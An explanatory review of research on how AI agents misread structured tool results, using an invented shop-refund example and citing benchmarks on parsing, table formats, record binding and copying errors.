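# How reliably AI agents read the results of their tools, and how reading errors are caught before they act

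## What happens between a tool's answer and an agent's next action?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through a surrounding program. The model itself only produces text, but the program connects it to tools, such as a database query, a web service or a command line, that let it look up an order, change a booking or send money. Every tool returns a result, usually as text, and the agent chooses its next action based on how it reads that text. The agent can misread the text even when the data are right and every program reports success. For example, a shop's customer service agent might issue a refund a hundred times too large without any error message appearing in the log.

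### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes its work as a cycle, which runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model a request: the conversation so far, plus descriptions of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies. A reply that asks for a tool contains a tool call, which gives the tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format.
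3. The harness decides whether the call may run, and runs it.
4. The harness parses what the tool returns and adds it to the context, the text that the model receives with its next request.
5. The model reads the longer context and replies again, with another call or with a final answer.

The model reaches the database only by sending a request to the harness, which may refuse it. Several calls can run at once and finish out of order, so each carries an id, and the harness has to attach every result to the call with the same id. Joshi notes that this matching can fail when a harness retries a reply that broke off, because the new calls may reuse the old ids, leaving one id with two results.

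The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a simple example of a result, in which a weather lookup for New York returns a few words of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and a field named `isError` with the value false. A tool that times out or rejects a login can report the error, and the agent can then react to it, but there is normally no such signal when the agent misreads a result.

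### The refund example

A small invented case makes the steps concrete. Anna Berg writes to a shop: she has sent back some goods and wants whatever money the shop still owes her. The agent calls a tool that lists returned orders under the surname Berg. The tool returns JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and their values:

```json
{
  "orders": [
    {"order_id": 1041, "customer": "Anna Berg", "amount_cents": 1250,  "refunded_on": "2026-11-03"},
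    {"order_id": 1042, "customer": "Anna Berg", "amount_cents": 4599,  "refunded_on": null},
    {"order_id": 1043, "customer": "Anne Berg", "amount_cents": 12900, "refunded_on": "2026-11-10"}
  ],
  "next_page": "p2"
}
```

Amounts are in cents, so 4599 means $45.99. The value `null` means the field is empty, so the shop has not yet refunded order 1042. The last field shows that the list continues on a second page, which the agent has not fetched. That page contains another of Anna's orders, 1044, which is worth $30.00 and has not been refunded either. The agent should fetch the second page and then refund $45.99 and $30.00, a total of $75.99. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount in dollars.

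### Parsing checks form only

Software parses a tool's answer mechanically, using brackets and commas to split the text into fields and rejecting it if the brackets do not match. Given a schema, a machine-readable description of the expected fields, it can also check that `amount_cents` is a whole number and that `refunded_on` is a date or empty. A proposed change to the Model Context Protocol would allow a tool's structured result to be any JSON value, even a bare `null`, that conforms to the tool's output schema.

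The Berg list passes such a check, and it would still pass if Anna's and Anne's amounts were swapped. The parser doesn't determine which order belongs to whom, what a cent is, or whether the three orders are the only ones, so the model has to. The model's reading is hard to inspect because it shows only in what the agent says or does next.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, required answers in a fixed JSON format. For an open-weights Qwen model, the software enforced the format by blocking every token (a short unit of text) that did not fit it. This also blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model could not look anything up in the document. It still produced an answer in the required format, with made-up source text. The value was correct, so the accuracy check counted the answer as a success. Only the empty record of tool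 calls showed that the model had not read the document.

### Three places where the truth goes missing

For Anna to get the right refund, four things must be consistent: the true state of her orders and payments, the tool result, the agent's reading of it, and the action. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this by treating tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The agent cannot access the hidden state *s*ₜ. It receives an observation *o*ₜ, which includes the outputs of its tools, and chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ). The rule that leads from history to action is the policy, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ).

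This notation has no separate symbol for the agent's reading of the tool's answer, which happens somewhere inside π. Treating the reading as a separate step helps trace errors. For example, an agent may correctly state that the shop owes Anna $45.99 on order 1042 and then call the refund tool with order number 1041. Better reading would not have prevented this error, because the agent read the answer correctly and then made the wrong call.

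Information can go missing in the tool, in the harness or in the model.

A source error starts in the tool. Suppose that the shop refunded order 1042 this morning, but the lookup uses yesterday's copy of the database. The `null` is then false, and the agent reads it correctly but pays Anna twice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found such errors in live commercial services. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform carried the test calls. In one people-search service, a query for the seniority `vp` at companies within a certain size range returned 28,417 results. The same query with `vice_president` returned zero, because the service did not use that term. With the size range written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as with no size range, so it had evidently dropped the filter. All four calls returned the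 web's standard code for success.

The harness can lose information that the tool delivered correctly. Many harnesses shorten long results to save room. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the effect in their own agent, which looks for faults in recordings of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, and every cut left broken JSON. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window, so the cuts weren't needed to make room. The fields always came in the same order, so the cuts always affected the same ones. Within the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and a neighbouring list in 99.3%.

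Other harnesses also shorten tool outputs. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed seven agent frameworks and found one that keeps only the first 500 characters of a serialized tool output and another that deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Joshi lists a less drastic option, in which the harness saves the full output to a file and sends the model a preview and the file's location, though the model then has to fetch the rest.

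Whether such cuts produce wrong answers depends on what else the agent can see. When Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into a repaired version of their agent, it named the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut, but needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. The culprit was a busy process that also showed up elsewhere. In the earlier runs, faults scored between 0 and 24 out of 60 when their evidence was in the list that was usually missing, and between 40 and 55 otherwise, but the researchers consider it an open question whether the cut caused the difference. A wrong answer seems more likely with the Berg list. Its `next_page` field comes last, so a cut at a fixed length removes it first, and a missing bracket is the only sign of order 1044 in the remaining text.

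A harness can also add false information to a tool's result. In one mode, Joshi's own harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished. If the command had been a refund, the agent would have had good reason to issue it again.

The remaining failure is a reading error, in which a correct tool result reaches the model, but the model misreads it as supporting a claim it does not.

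Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, tried to locate failures along this whole chain. They audited 15 scientific databases as used by an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and confirmed 91 failures that produced no warning. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that adapts an interface for an agent. One wrapper, for instance, left out the field that shows which laboratory submissions count towards a gene variant's overall classification. Misinterpretation by the agent was uncommon and occurred with six of the 15 databases. As Singh and colleagues warn, these shares are a poor guide to agents in general. Their search started from mismatches between websites, interfaces, wrappers and documentation, so it was bound to find mostly failures that occur before results reach the model. The audit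 does show that an agent can read a result correctly and still lack information it needs.

### Four wrong refunds

Even with a sound tool result in its context, the model can go wrong on the Berg list in at least four ways.

The agent can misread a field. If it reads 4599 as dollars, Anna receives $4,599.00. Here the field's name gives the unit, but many tools don't provide that information. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, one genomics database scored its findings as −10 × log₁₀(*Q*), where *Q* is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 50 means *Q* = 0.00001. The agent misread the score as a generic confidence rating.

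The model can merge two records. It joins the empty refund date of order 1042 to the amount of order 1043, and Anna receives a $129.00 refund for Anne's purchase. Every value in this refund occurs in the tool result, but the combination is false.

The model can invent a value. The neighbouring orders have refund dates, so it supplies a plausible one for order 1042, such as November 5. It then tells Anna that the shop has already refunded the order, and issues no refund. Empty fields make this error more likely because their meaning varies. In the shop's data, `null` means "not yet refunded", but one database in the same audit returned `null` for the organism that a metabolic model describes, even though the database's website displayed it.

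The agent can also mistake an incomplete list for a complete one. It stops after the first page, refunds $45.99 and tells Anna that the matter is closed, which leaves her $30.00 short. This is a reading error because the result the agent received included a marker for the second page. If the harness had cut off the marker, it would be a harness error, and if the tool had never sent one, it would be a source error. Someone who sees only the $45.99 refund cannot tell whether the agent, the harness or the tool needs repair.

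### What failure taxonomies call it

Most recent catalogues of agent failures treat misreading as a separate category, but they name it differently. In *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark for legal agents, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "Tool-Call Error" (the wrong tool, or wrong arguments) from "Observation Misuse", in which the tool returns correct content and the model misreads it. In their examples, which are close to the Berg case, a model reads a case date of 2018 as 2008, or reads only the first of five statutes that a search returned. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has an "Interpretation Error", which also covers misranking and miscalculation. *AgentRx* (2026) uses "Misinterpretation of Tool Output". *TRAIL* (2025) uses nearly the same name and distinguishes these errors from cases where an agent makes up a tool's output.

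The most detailed description comes from *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which studied small and mid-sized Qwen models in simulated customer service. The six causes it lists under "Incorrect Retrieval from Complex Tool Outputs" include wrong values (ids, prices, dates), data attributed to the wrong entity, miscounts, and relevant data that the agent overlooked. These cover the misread amount, the merged records and the ignored second page. The invented refund date could also belong here, as a statement that differs from the tool output, but *FAMA* lists the use of data that neither user nor tool provided under violations of the shop's policy. Counts of reading errors from different taxonomies are therefore not directly comparable.

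In all of these cases, the agent makes a mistake about data that was not meant to deceive it. In prompt injection, by contrast, a tool result carries hostile instructions that take over the run. *AgentAtlas* (2026) classifies prompt injection separately, as unsafe trust of external content.

Some catalogues of agent failures have no category for misread tool results. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, condensed 27 papers into six clusters of failure; one covers faulty tool calls and their parameters, but none is named for misread results. *AgentRobustBench* sorts failed answers into wrong, omitted and empty tool calls. It injects six kinds of error message into tool results, such as a timeout or a rejected login, so the agent can always see that something failed. Its "observation" tests alter the wording of the user's question and the tool descriptions but leave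 the tool results unchanged. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues report that these changes reduced the accuracy of their 21 models, most of them open models of up to 32 billion parameters, by less than 5%, but this figure doesn't measure how well the models read tool results.

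## How accurately do models read structured results?

Researchers can test reading alone by giving a model a correct tool result and a question about it, with no tools to choose and no action to take. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) did this with real JSON from six web services, which covered hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The researchers, most of them at IBM, put 1,298 questions to 15 models and used short programs to compute the correct answers from the same JSON. The tool results averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service.

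### Finding a value and selecting records

Of the questions, 580 were extractive, which means they asked for one value, such as the number of available rooms of a certain type. Another 394 required filtering, such as listing every hotel with free parking. The remaining 324 required aggregation, which combines several records into one answer, such as a count.

Models answered the extractive questions much more accurately than the filtering and aggregation questions. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly from the JSON, got 94.8% of the extractive questions right, 41.9% of the filtering questions and 59.6% of the aggregation questions. GPT-4o scored 91.4%, 44.4% and 46.0%, respectively.

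Anna's refund belongs with the harder questions because the agent has to pick out her orders that have no refund date and then add up their amounts. A score above 90% on looking up single values is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would get the refund right.

Some of the failures are due to the scoring. Kate and colleagues mainly used exact match, which ignores differences in case, spacing, list order and rounding but counts a wordy answer as wrong. GPT-oss-120b scored 0% on filtering when it answered directly and 60% when it wrote code to process the JSON, and misreading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, accuracy stayed well below 90% even when the answers were judged by meaning, using another model that often accepted wrong answers.

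Kate and colleagues merged records into JSON objects of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens and found that accuracy generally fell as the objects grew. It fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, the largest drop. At 80,000 tokens, they also moved the record containing the answer through eight positions. Models tended to do better when the record came near the end, so a shop that lists its newest orders first would make them harder for such a model to read accurately. Position changed accuracy by between 5% (GPT-4o) and 75% (Mistral Large).

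Irrelevant data seems to cause many of these errors. When Kate and colleagues used the answer programs to cut the JSON to the fields each question needed, its average length fell to about a twelfth of the original and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. An agent in real use has no such program, so these gains are an upper bound on what trimming can achieve.

### Spreadsheets and newer models

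Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and several newer models on the same questions, so its results can be used to estimate the progress since then.

The researchers started with eight real spreadsheets in which private equity funds describe the companies they have bought. They kept the layouts, replaced the contents with invented data, and made two altered versions of each file, for a total of 24 files. The models received one question at a time, along with a whole file as text and a minimal prompt. Each model received about 500 questions, built from 16 templates.

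GPT-4o answered 54.1% correctly, compared with 82.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores depend on a setting that lets the model reason before it answers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.7%, so an operator who turns it off to save time may lose most of the improvement over GPT-4o. Ravnik and colleagues caution that vendors change several things at once in their reasoning modes, so the extra reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

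The gap between simple and complex questions remained. The table gives pooled accuracy for the three best configurations and for all ten:

| Task | Example | Best three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | Is this company realized or unrealized? | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Listing | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 93.3% | 85.5% |
| Filtering | Which funds have unrealized investments? | 84.1% | 70.9% |
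| Sorting | Order the companies by earnings at purchase | 79.2% | 37.5% |
| Aggregation | What is the average company value per fund? | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Counting | How many unrealized investments per fund? | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Complex aggregation | What is the median ratio of debt to earnings? | 33.3% | 19.6% |

On questions about the purchase value of one named company, four of the five best models made no mistakes. Models start to struggle when an answer depends on many cells. The scores in the lower rows of the table therefore reflect both reading the right cells and calculating with them, which the benchmark doesn't separate.

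The scoring was also lenient, since it could accept an answer that was off by less than 5% of the correct value. By that standard, a refund of $47.99 instead of $45.99 would count as correct.

Large files were harder for most models. On the largest file, with 152 companies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 55% even with reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82%. For the three best configurations, accuracy fell by about 0.23 percentage points per 1,000 characters, but length explained only 30% of the variation between files (*R*² = 0.30).

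Layout also affected accuracy. Models averaged 55.2% on one altered version of a spreadsheet and 86.2% on another, although both had the same number of companies. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that the first was hard because it had no column naming the fund, but that can't fully explain the difference, since the second lacked the column too. The second may have been easier because it had a row of averages under each fund, which marks where the fund ends and directly answers some of the questions.

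All of these results also depend on how the researchers turned the spreadsheets into text. Their conversion wrote each row as a line of values separated by commas, and it lost several things that a person looking at the spreadsheet would see:

- A merged cell keeps its value only in its top-left position, and the rest of it becomes blank. If one cell reading "Anna Berg" covered orders 1041 and 1042, the text would show no customer for 1042.
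- Row numbers and column letters disappear, so the model cannot use them to count rows or keep its place.
- Number formats disappear. An amount that the spreadsheet displays as $1.2M becomes 1200000.0, without its currency.
- Colours, bold type and borders disappear, so a heading that separates two funds looks like any other row.

Ravnik and colleagues believe that most errors would persist under a better conversion, since sorting and arithmetic fail so often, but they tested only one. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from Databricks, agents had to find and combine figures from 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. They scored 34.1% on average with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Converting the documents to a more structured form improved their scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. The agents also had to search for the right pages, so their low scores don't measure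 reading alone.

Other tests of recent models also show accuracy falling as questions become more complex. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile network standards. Given the right table, Qwen3-32B answered 94.7% of direct lookups correctly but only 62.5% of questions that combined several criteria. It scored 100% on the smallest tables and 88% on the largest. Models counted poorly in the spreadsheets, but Qwen3-32B answered 92.4% of counting questions correctly here, perhaps because it could choose from a list of answers and most of the tables had no more than 20 rows.

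The highest score comes from a narrower task, extracting calcium-binding measurements from research articles. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did this with 99.5% accuracy. The articles are not tool results, and models often returned extra values that the researchers could not match to their reference data. Still, the score suggests that the best models now rarely misread a clearly stated value.

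Putting more raw output in an agent's context doesn't reliably improve its accuracy. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, a 2026 benchmark, has agents answer questions using a program that simulates water chemistry and often produces very long outputs. On 37 questions with long outputs, the paper compared two limits on how much raw output went into the context, one five times the other. With the higher limit, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.8% to 51.4% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 35.1% to 43.2% for GPT-5.1. These differences are only two or three questions each, so they show no clear effect, although the higher limit used far more tokens.

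Models may also have improved less at getting values right than at general reasoning. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that 21 models almost always produced valid JSON, but the share of correct values was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than the share of valid outputs. GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of the values right, only slightly more than the much older GPT-4.1, which got 78.3%. Because the models had to write JSON rather than answer questions about it, the errors could have come from writing as well as reading.

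### The same records in different formats

A harness can rewrite a tool result before the model sees it. JSON repeats every field name in every record, which uses a lot of tokens. CSV, a format with one record per line and commas between values, gives the names once at the top. The Berg list would look like this:

```
order_id,customer,amount_cents,refunded_on
1041,Anna Berg,1250,2026-11-03
1042,Anna Berg,4599,
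1043,Anne Berg,12900,2026-11-10
```

This is much shorter, but the `null` for order 1042 is now a blank, and as *JTON* (2026) points out, CSV cannot distinguish the two. The marker for the second page is also gone, because it belongs to no record and a plain CSV table has no place for it. A harness that made this conversion without keeping the marker elsewhere would hide Anna's other unpaid order.

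Markdown tables also give the field names once, in a header row, and separate the values with vertical bars. HTML wraps each cell in tags and can represent merged cells. YAML replaces most of JSON's punctuation with indentation but still repeats the field names, and *ONTO* (2026) found that it used only 1% to 6% fewer tokens than JSON.

One might expect CSV to be harder to read than JSON. In JSON, the label `amount_cents` is next to the value 4599, but in CSV the model has to work out that 4599 is the third value in its row and match it to the third name in the header, which may be thousands of tokens earlier.

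Models seem to read HTML, Markdown and CSV about equally accurately, at least for small tables. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in several formats and tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average accuracy was 81.2% with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with CSV, although the average table took 392 tokens in HTML and 149 in CSV. Accuracy was lower with LaTeX, a typesetting language, at 77.7%, largely because some models gave more answers that the scoring software couldn't process.

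This test would be expected to show small differences because Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the same answer as the model that wrote it. That probably removed many questions that were hard to read in any format. On a set of real tables with nested headers, accuracy fell to about 29%, and LaTeX was nearly level with HTML. The ranking of formats changed with the tables, and the choice of tables affected accuracy far more than the format did.

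Studies disagree most about whether models read tables better as images or as text. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 700 questions with each table as text or as an image. GPT-5.2 did somewhat better with text, while the format made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. In *TeleTables*, images were clearly worse. But in *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) found images better than text on all three of their datasets, most clearly on questions about Wikipedia tables. The table shows accuracy in percent; a range covers images made from different source formats.

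| Study and model | JSON | CSV | Markdown | HTML | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, average of five models | – | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.2 | – |
| Ahsan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 65.4 | 65.7 | 65.1–65.4 |
| Ahsan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | – | – | 58.0 | 57.4 | 54.5–56.1 |
| Ahsan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 53.3 | 53.4 | 49.3–50.3 |
| Ezzakri and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | – | – | 85.6 | 77.2 |
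| Kwok and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, Wikipedia tables | 72.2 | – | 71.2 | – | 81.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the questions differ. Ahsan and colleagues, for example, deliberately made half of their questions hard ones.

Qwen3-VL-8B appears in two of the studies with opposite results, so the model can't explain the disagreement, but the setup might. Ahsan and colleagues asked for an answer straight away, whereas Kwok and colleagues let the model work through the table in several steps and showed it the table's current state as it went. In the second setup, the model took about nine steps with JSON and fewer than six with images, so it had fewer chances to make an error with images. Kwok and colleagues also used a small sample, with a stated uncertainty of about three points per score. On their other two datasets, the image beat the better of JSON and Markdown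 by only one or two points.

The format that helps models answer correctly can also differ from the one that helps them identify where the answer came from. *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to identify the table cells that support an answer. They did this best with images and worst with JSON, even though they often answered questions better from text. This matters if a harness requires an agent to cite the field behind each refund.

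Switching to an unfamiliar format is riskier than choosing between common ones. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, replaced JSON in working agents with TOON and TRON, two compact notations that avoid repeating field names. They tested five configurations of open-weight models. When they changed only the models' input, the effect on average accuracy ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss with TRON, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points with TOON. The effects were erratic. With TOON, Mistral Small fell from 89% to 53% on part of one benchmark but gained 13 points on another. Both the tool descriptions and results were in the new notation, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from misread results.

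In a larger comparison, *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) ran 9,649 trials in which 11 models wrote database queries from information in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON. Kutschka and Geiger report that the format made no significant difference to total accuracy (*p* = 0.484), although individual models' accuracy changed by between −7.7% and +2.7%. Frontier models beat open ones by 21 points. A shop choosing how to present its order list would probably gain more from a better model than from a new format, but it would still be worth testing formats with the model it uses.

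### Misread fields in the refund example

Overall accuracy scores don't show which fields models misread. There is less evidence on particular kinds of field, and much of it consists of error categories and single examples.

Agents may misread units, especially when a field is called `amount` and the record doesn't show whether it is in dollars or cents. Several financial benchmarks have error categories for this. *Fin-RATE* (2026) lists confusion between millions and billions and mismatched currencies, and the grading instructions of *FinRetrieval* (2026) give a thousandfold difference as an example of an error to report. *BuySideFlow* (2026) distinguishes a calculation at the wrong scale from a correct calculation presented with the wrong unit. In the refund example, an agent making the first error would refund Anna $4,599.00 instead of $45.99, while an agent making the second would refund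 the correct amount but tell her it was $4,599.00.

An error category shows that researchers consider the error possible, but not how often it happens. The same is true of an example in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026), in which a model copies a revenue figure correctly but ignores the note "in millions". The paper describes the answer as off by a factor of 1,000, but ignoring that note would make it off by a factor of a million.

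*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in models' written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Unit errors reduced accuracy by about 9% on average. Models often detected and checked planted arithmetic mistakes, but they tended to carry unit errors through to the answer. The errors did not come from tool results, but the finding suggests that an agent that misreads 4599 as dollars may not correct itself later.

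Time zones can cause a similar problem, as in this hypothetical example. Anna's order has a field `returned_at` with the value `2026-11-30T23:30:00Z`. The final Z means Coordinated Universal Time, so the return was made at 00:30 on December 1 in Berlin. If the shop accepts returns until the end of November, Berlin time, Anna was half an hour late, but an agent that reads only the date would approve the refund. *Fin-RATE* has a category for a related mistake, taking a figure from the wrong period, such as a quarter instead of a year.

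A code's meaning may be known only within the shop that uses it. A `status` field with the value 3 might mean "refund approved" in one shop and "refund sent" in another. If the model guesses wrong, Anna gets her refund twice or not at all. This example is also invented, but the audit by Singh and colleagues describes a real case of the same problem, in which an agent mistook a genomics score for a confidence rating.

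The best evidence is for confusion between similarly named fields, because Kate and colleagues found it in real tool results. They examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and identified it as one of four main types of error, but didn't give its share of the failures. The hotel room data had three fields for a room's name, `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, with different values, and models returned the wrong one. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports similar confusion in newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, when a document contains several items of the same kind, such as dates. The same error could occur with the shop's data if it had a second field, `refundable_cents`, with the value 3999 because the shop deducts $6.00 for return shipping. An agent that refunded `amount_cents` would then pay Anna too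 much, even though it had read the number and its unit correctly.

The same field name can refer to different things at different levels of the JSON. One question in the dataset by Kate and colleagues asked where flight 1406 arrives. The data described a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and it had an `arrivalAirport` field for the whole journey and another for each of the two flights. Flight 1406 goes to Helsinki, but the model answered with the code for Stockholm.

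## Why do models mix up records and miscopy values?

To refund order 1042, the agent has to find the amount that belongs to that order and then copy the order number correctly into its call to the refund tool. Researchers call the first task binding, which means keeping each value attached to its record. An ordinary program does both tasks reliably because it stores each record separately and copies text character by character. A language model has to work out, for every token it writes, which part of the earlier text to use. Laboratory studies of this help explain how Anne's amount could end up in Anna's refund, and why models sometimes get a long number wrong.

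### Three ways to find a value

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding with lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question such as what Tim loves. Each clause plays the role of a record. They found that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the record's place in the list. Tim is in the fourth clause, so the model takes its answer from the fourth clause.
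- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model takes its answer from the clause that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer straight to the answer. It matters most for questions such as who loves tea, where the answer comes first in its clause. Models process text from left to right, so at "Tim" the model can't yet store that tea comes next. At "tea", however, it can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the question then retrieves.

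In the Berg list, each order number comes before its amount, so the lexical mechanism should be more useful for finding the amount of order 1042, and the reflexive mechanism should be more useful for finding the order whose amount is 4599.

The three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and replaced part of its internal state in the first run with the state from the second. The first text was the list above, with the question about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question was what Ann loves. They swapped the state at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model then finished the first text, and its answer depended on what the new state contained:

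| Information in the new state | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second clause | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

The model might also have answered "pie" because the new state already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that wasn't in the first text. The model did not answer "cod", so the state seems to have held a pointer with no target in the first text. When they swapped the state one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, it did answer "cod".

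### The middle of the list

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for clauses at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Some answers in the middle matched none of the three mechanisms, and most of these came from clauses near the one the positional mechanism indicated. The researchers also varied the list length from 3 to 20 clauses in two models, and the positional mechanism became less effective in the middle as the list grew.

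Models compensated with the other two mechanisms, relying mainly on the lexical one when the answer was the last item in its clause and on the reflexive one when it was the first.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score *Y*ᵢ that the model gives to the candidate answer in clause *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ · N(*i* | *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · 1[*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · 1[*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the clauses indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and the *w* terms are the mechanisms' weights. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that is larger when *p* is in the middle of the list. 1[*i* = *l*] equals 1 for clause *l* and 0 for every other clause. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each support a single clause, while the positional mechanism also gives some support to clauses near *p*.

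For Gemma 2 2B, the formula matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all clauses as equally likely (0.50).

This suggests how an agent could merge two orders. For example, a tool might return 20 orders, with Anna's order 1042 in the middle and Anne's order 1043 next to it. If the agent looks up the amount by order number, the lexical mechanism has a unique number to match, and the agent will probably find $45.99. But if it searches by customer, "Anna Berg" matches several orders, and "Anne Berg" is almost the same name. The agent then depends more on the positional mechanism, which also gives some support to the neighbouring order, so it may return Anne's $129.00. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used lists in which every name and item was different.

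The experiments also don't show how often models make such errors, because the swaps forced the mechanisms to disagree when they normally agree. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the right answer.

Longer records may make errors more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences between the clauses, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. Information about position almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest this could be why models have trouble with the middle of long texts. It would also fit Kate and colleagues' finding that the models they tested tended to read long JSON better when the relevant record was near the end.

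Anna has several orders, so the agent also has to find every record that contains her name. *Ref-Long* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar task on models that are now old. It gave each model 24 documents of about 1,000 tokens and asked which of them contained a certain number. In the hardest version, where the same numbers recurred in many documents, GPT-4o listed exactly the right documents 19% of the time. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, it scored 14% and two PhD students scored 92%. The students had kept an index of which numbers appeared where, and GPT-4o's score on the full set rose from 19% to 34% when the prompt told it to do the same.

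### Wrong answers from models that hold the right one

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured binding errors more directly. Its prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. The study tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of the questions correctly and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 94.3%. The other 14 models each got between 63 and 178 of 200 test questions wrong.

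The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right action from the model's internal state. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the probe was right in a median of 29% of cases, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight actions at random. The highest figure was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. So in some cases the model's internal state contained the right pairing, but the model did not use it.

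Pushing the internal state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models where the researchers tried it, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the pairing in the state can affect the answer. But the push also made some correct answers wrong, up to 36% of them. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a commercial model through an API couldn't apply it. The high score of Qwen2.5-14B suggests that eight simple pairs are too few to be very difficult for larger models.

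### Copying by position and by context

After the agent finds the right order, it still has to copy the order number. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of copying a string.

In position-based copying, the model calculates the position of the next token it will write, say the 40th, and copies the 40th token of the source. This works for any string, but the model has to calculate the distance between a token and its copy, which changes with the length of the string. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer (the standard design of language models) with one layer and the usual kinds of position information cannot copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. A two-layer transformer can, so the much deeper models in use should be able to copy by position, but training may not lead them to do it.

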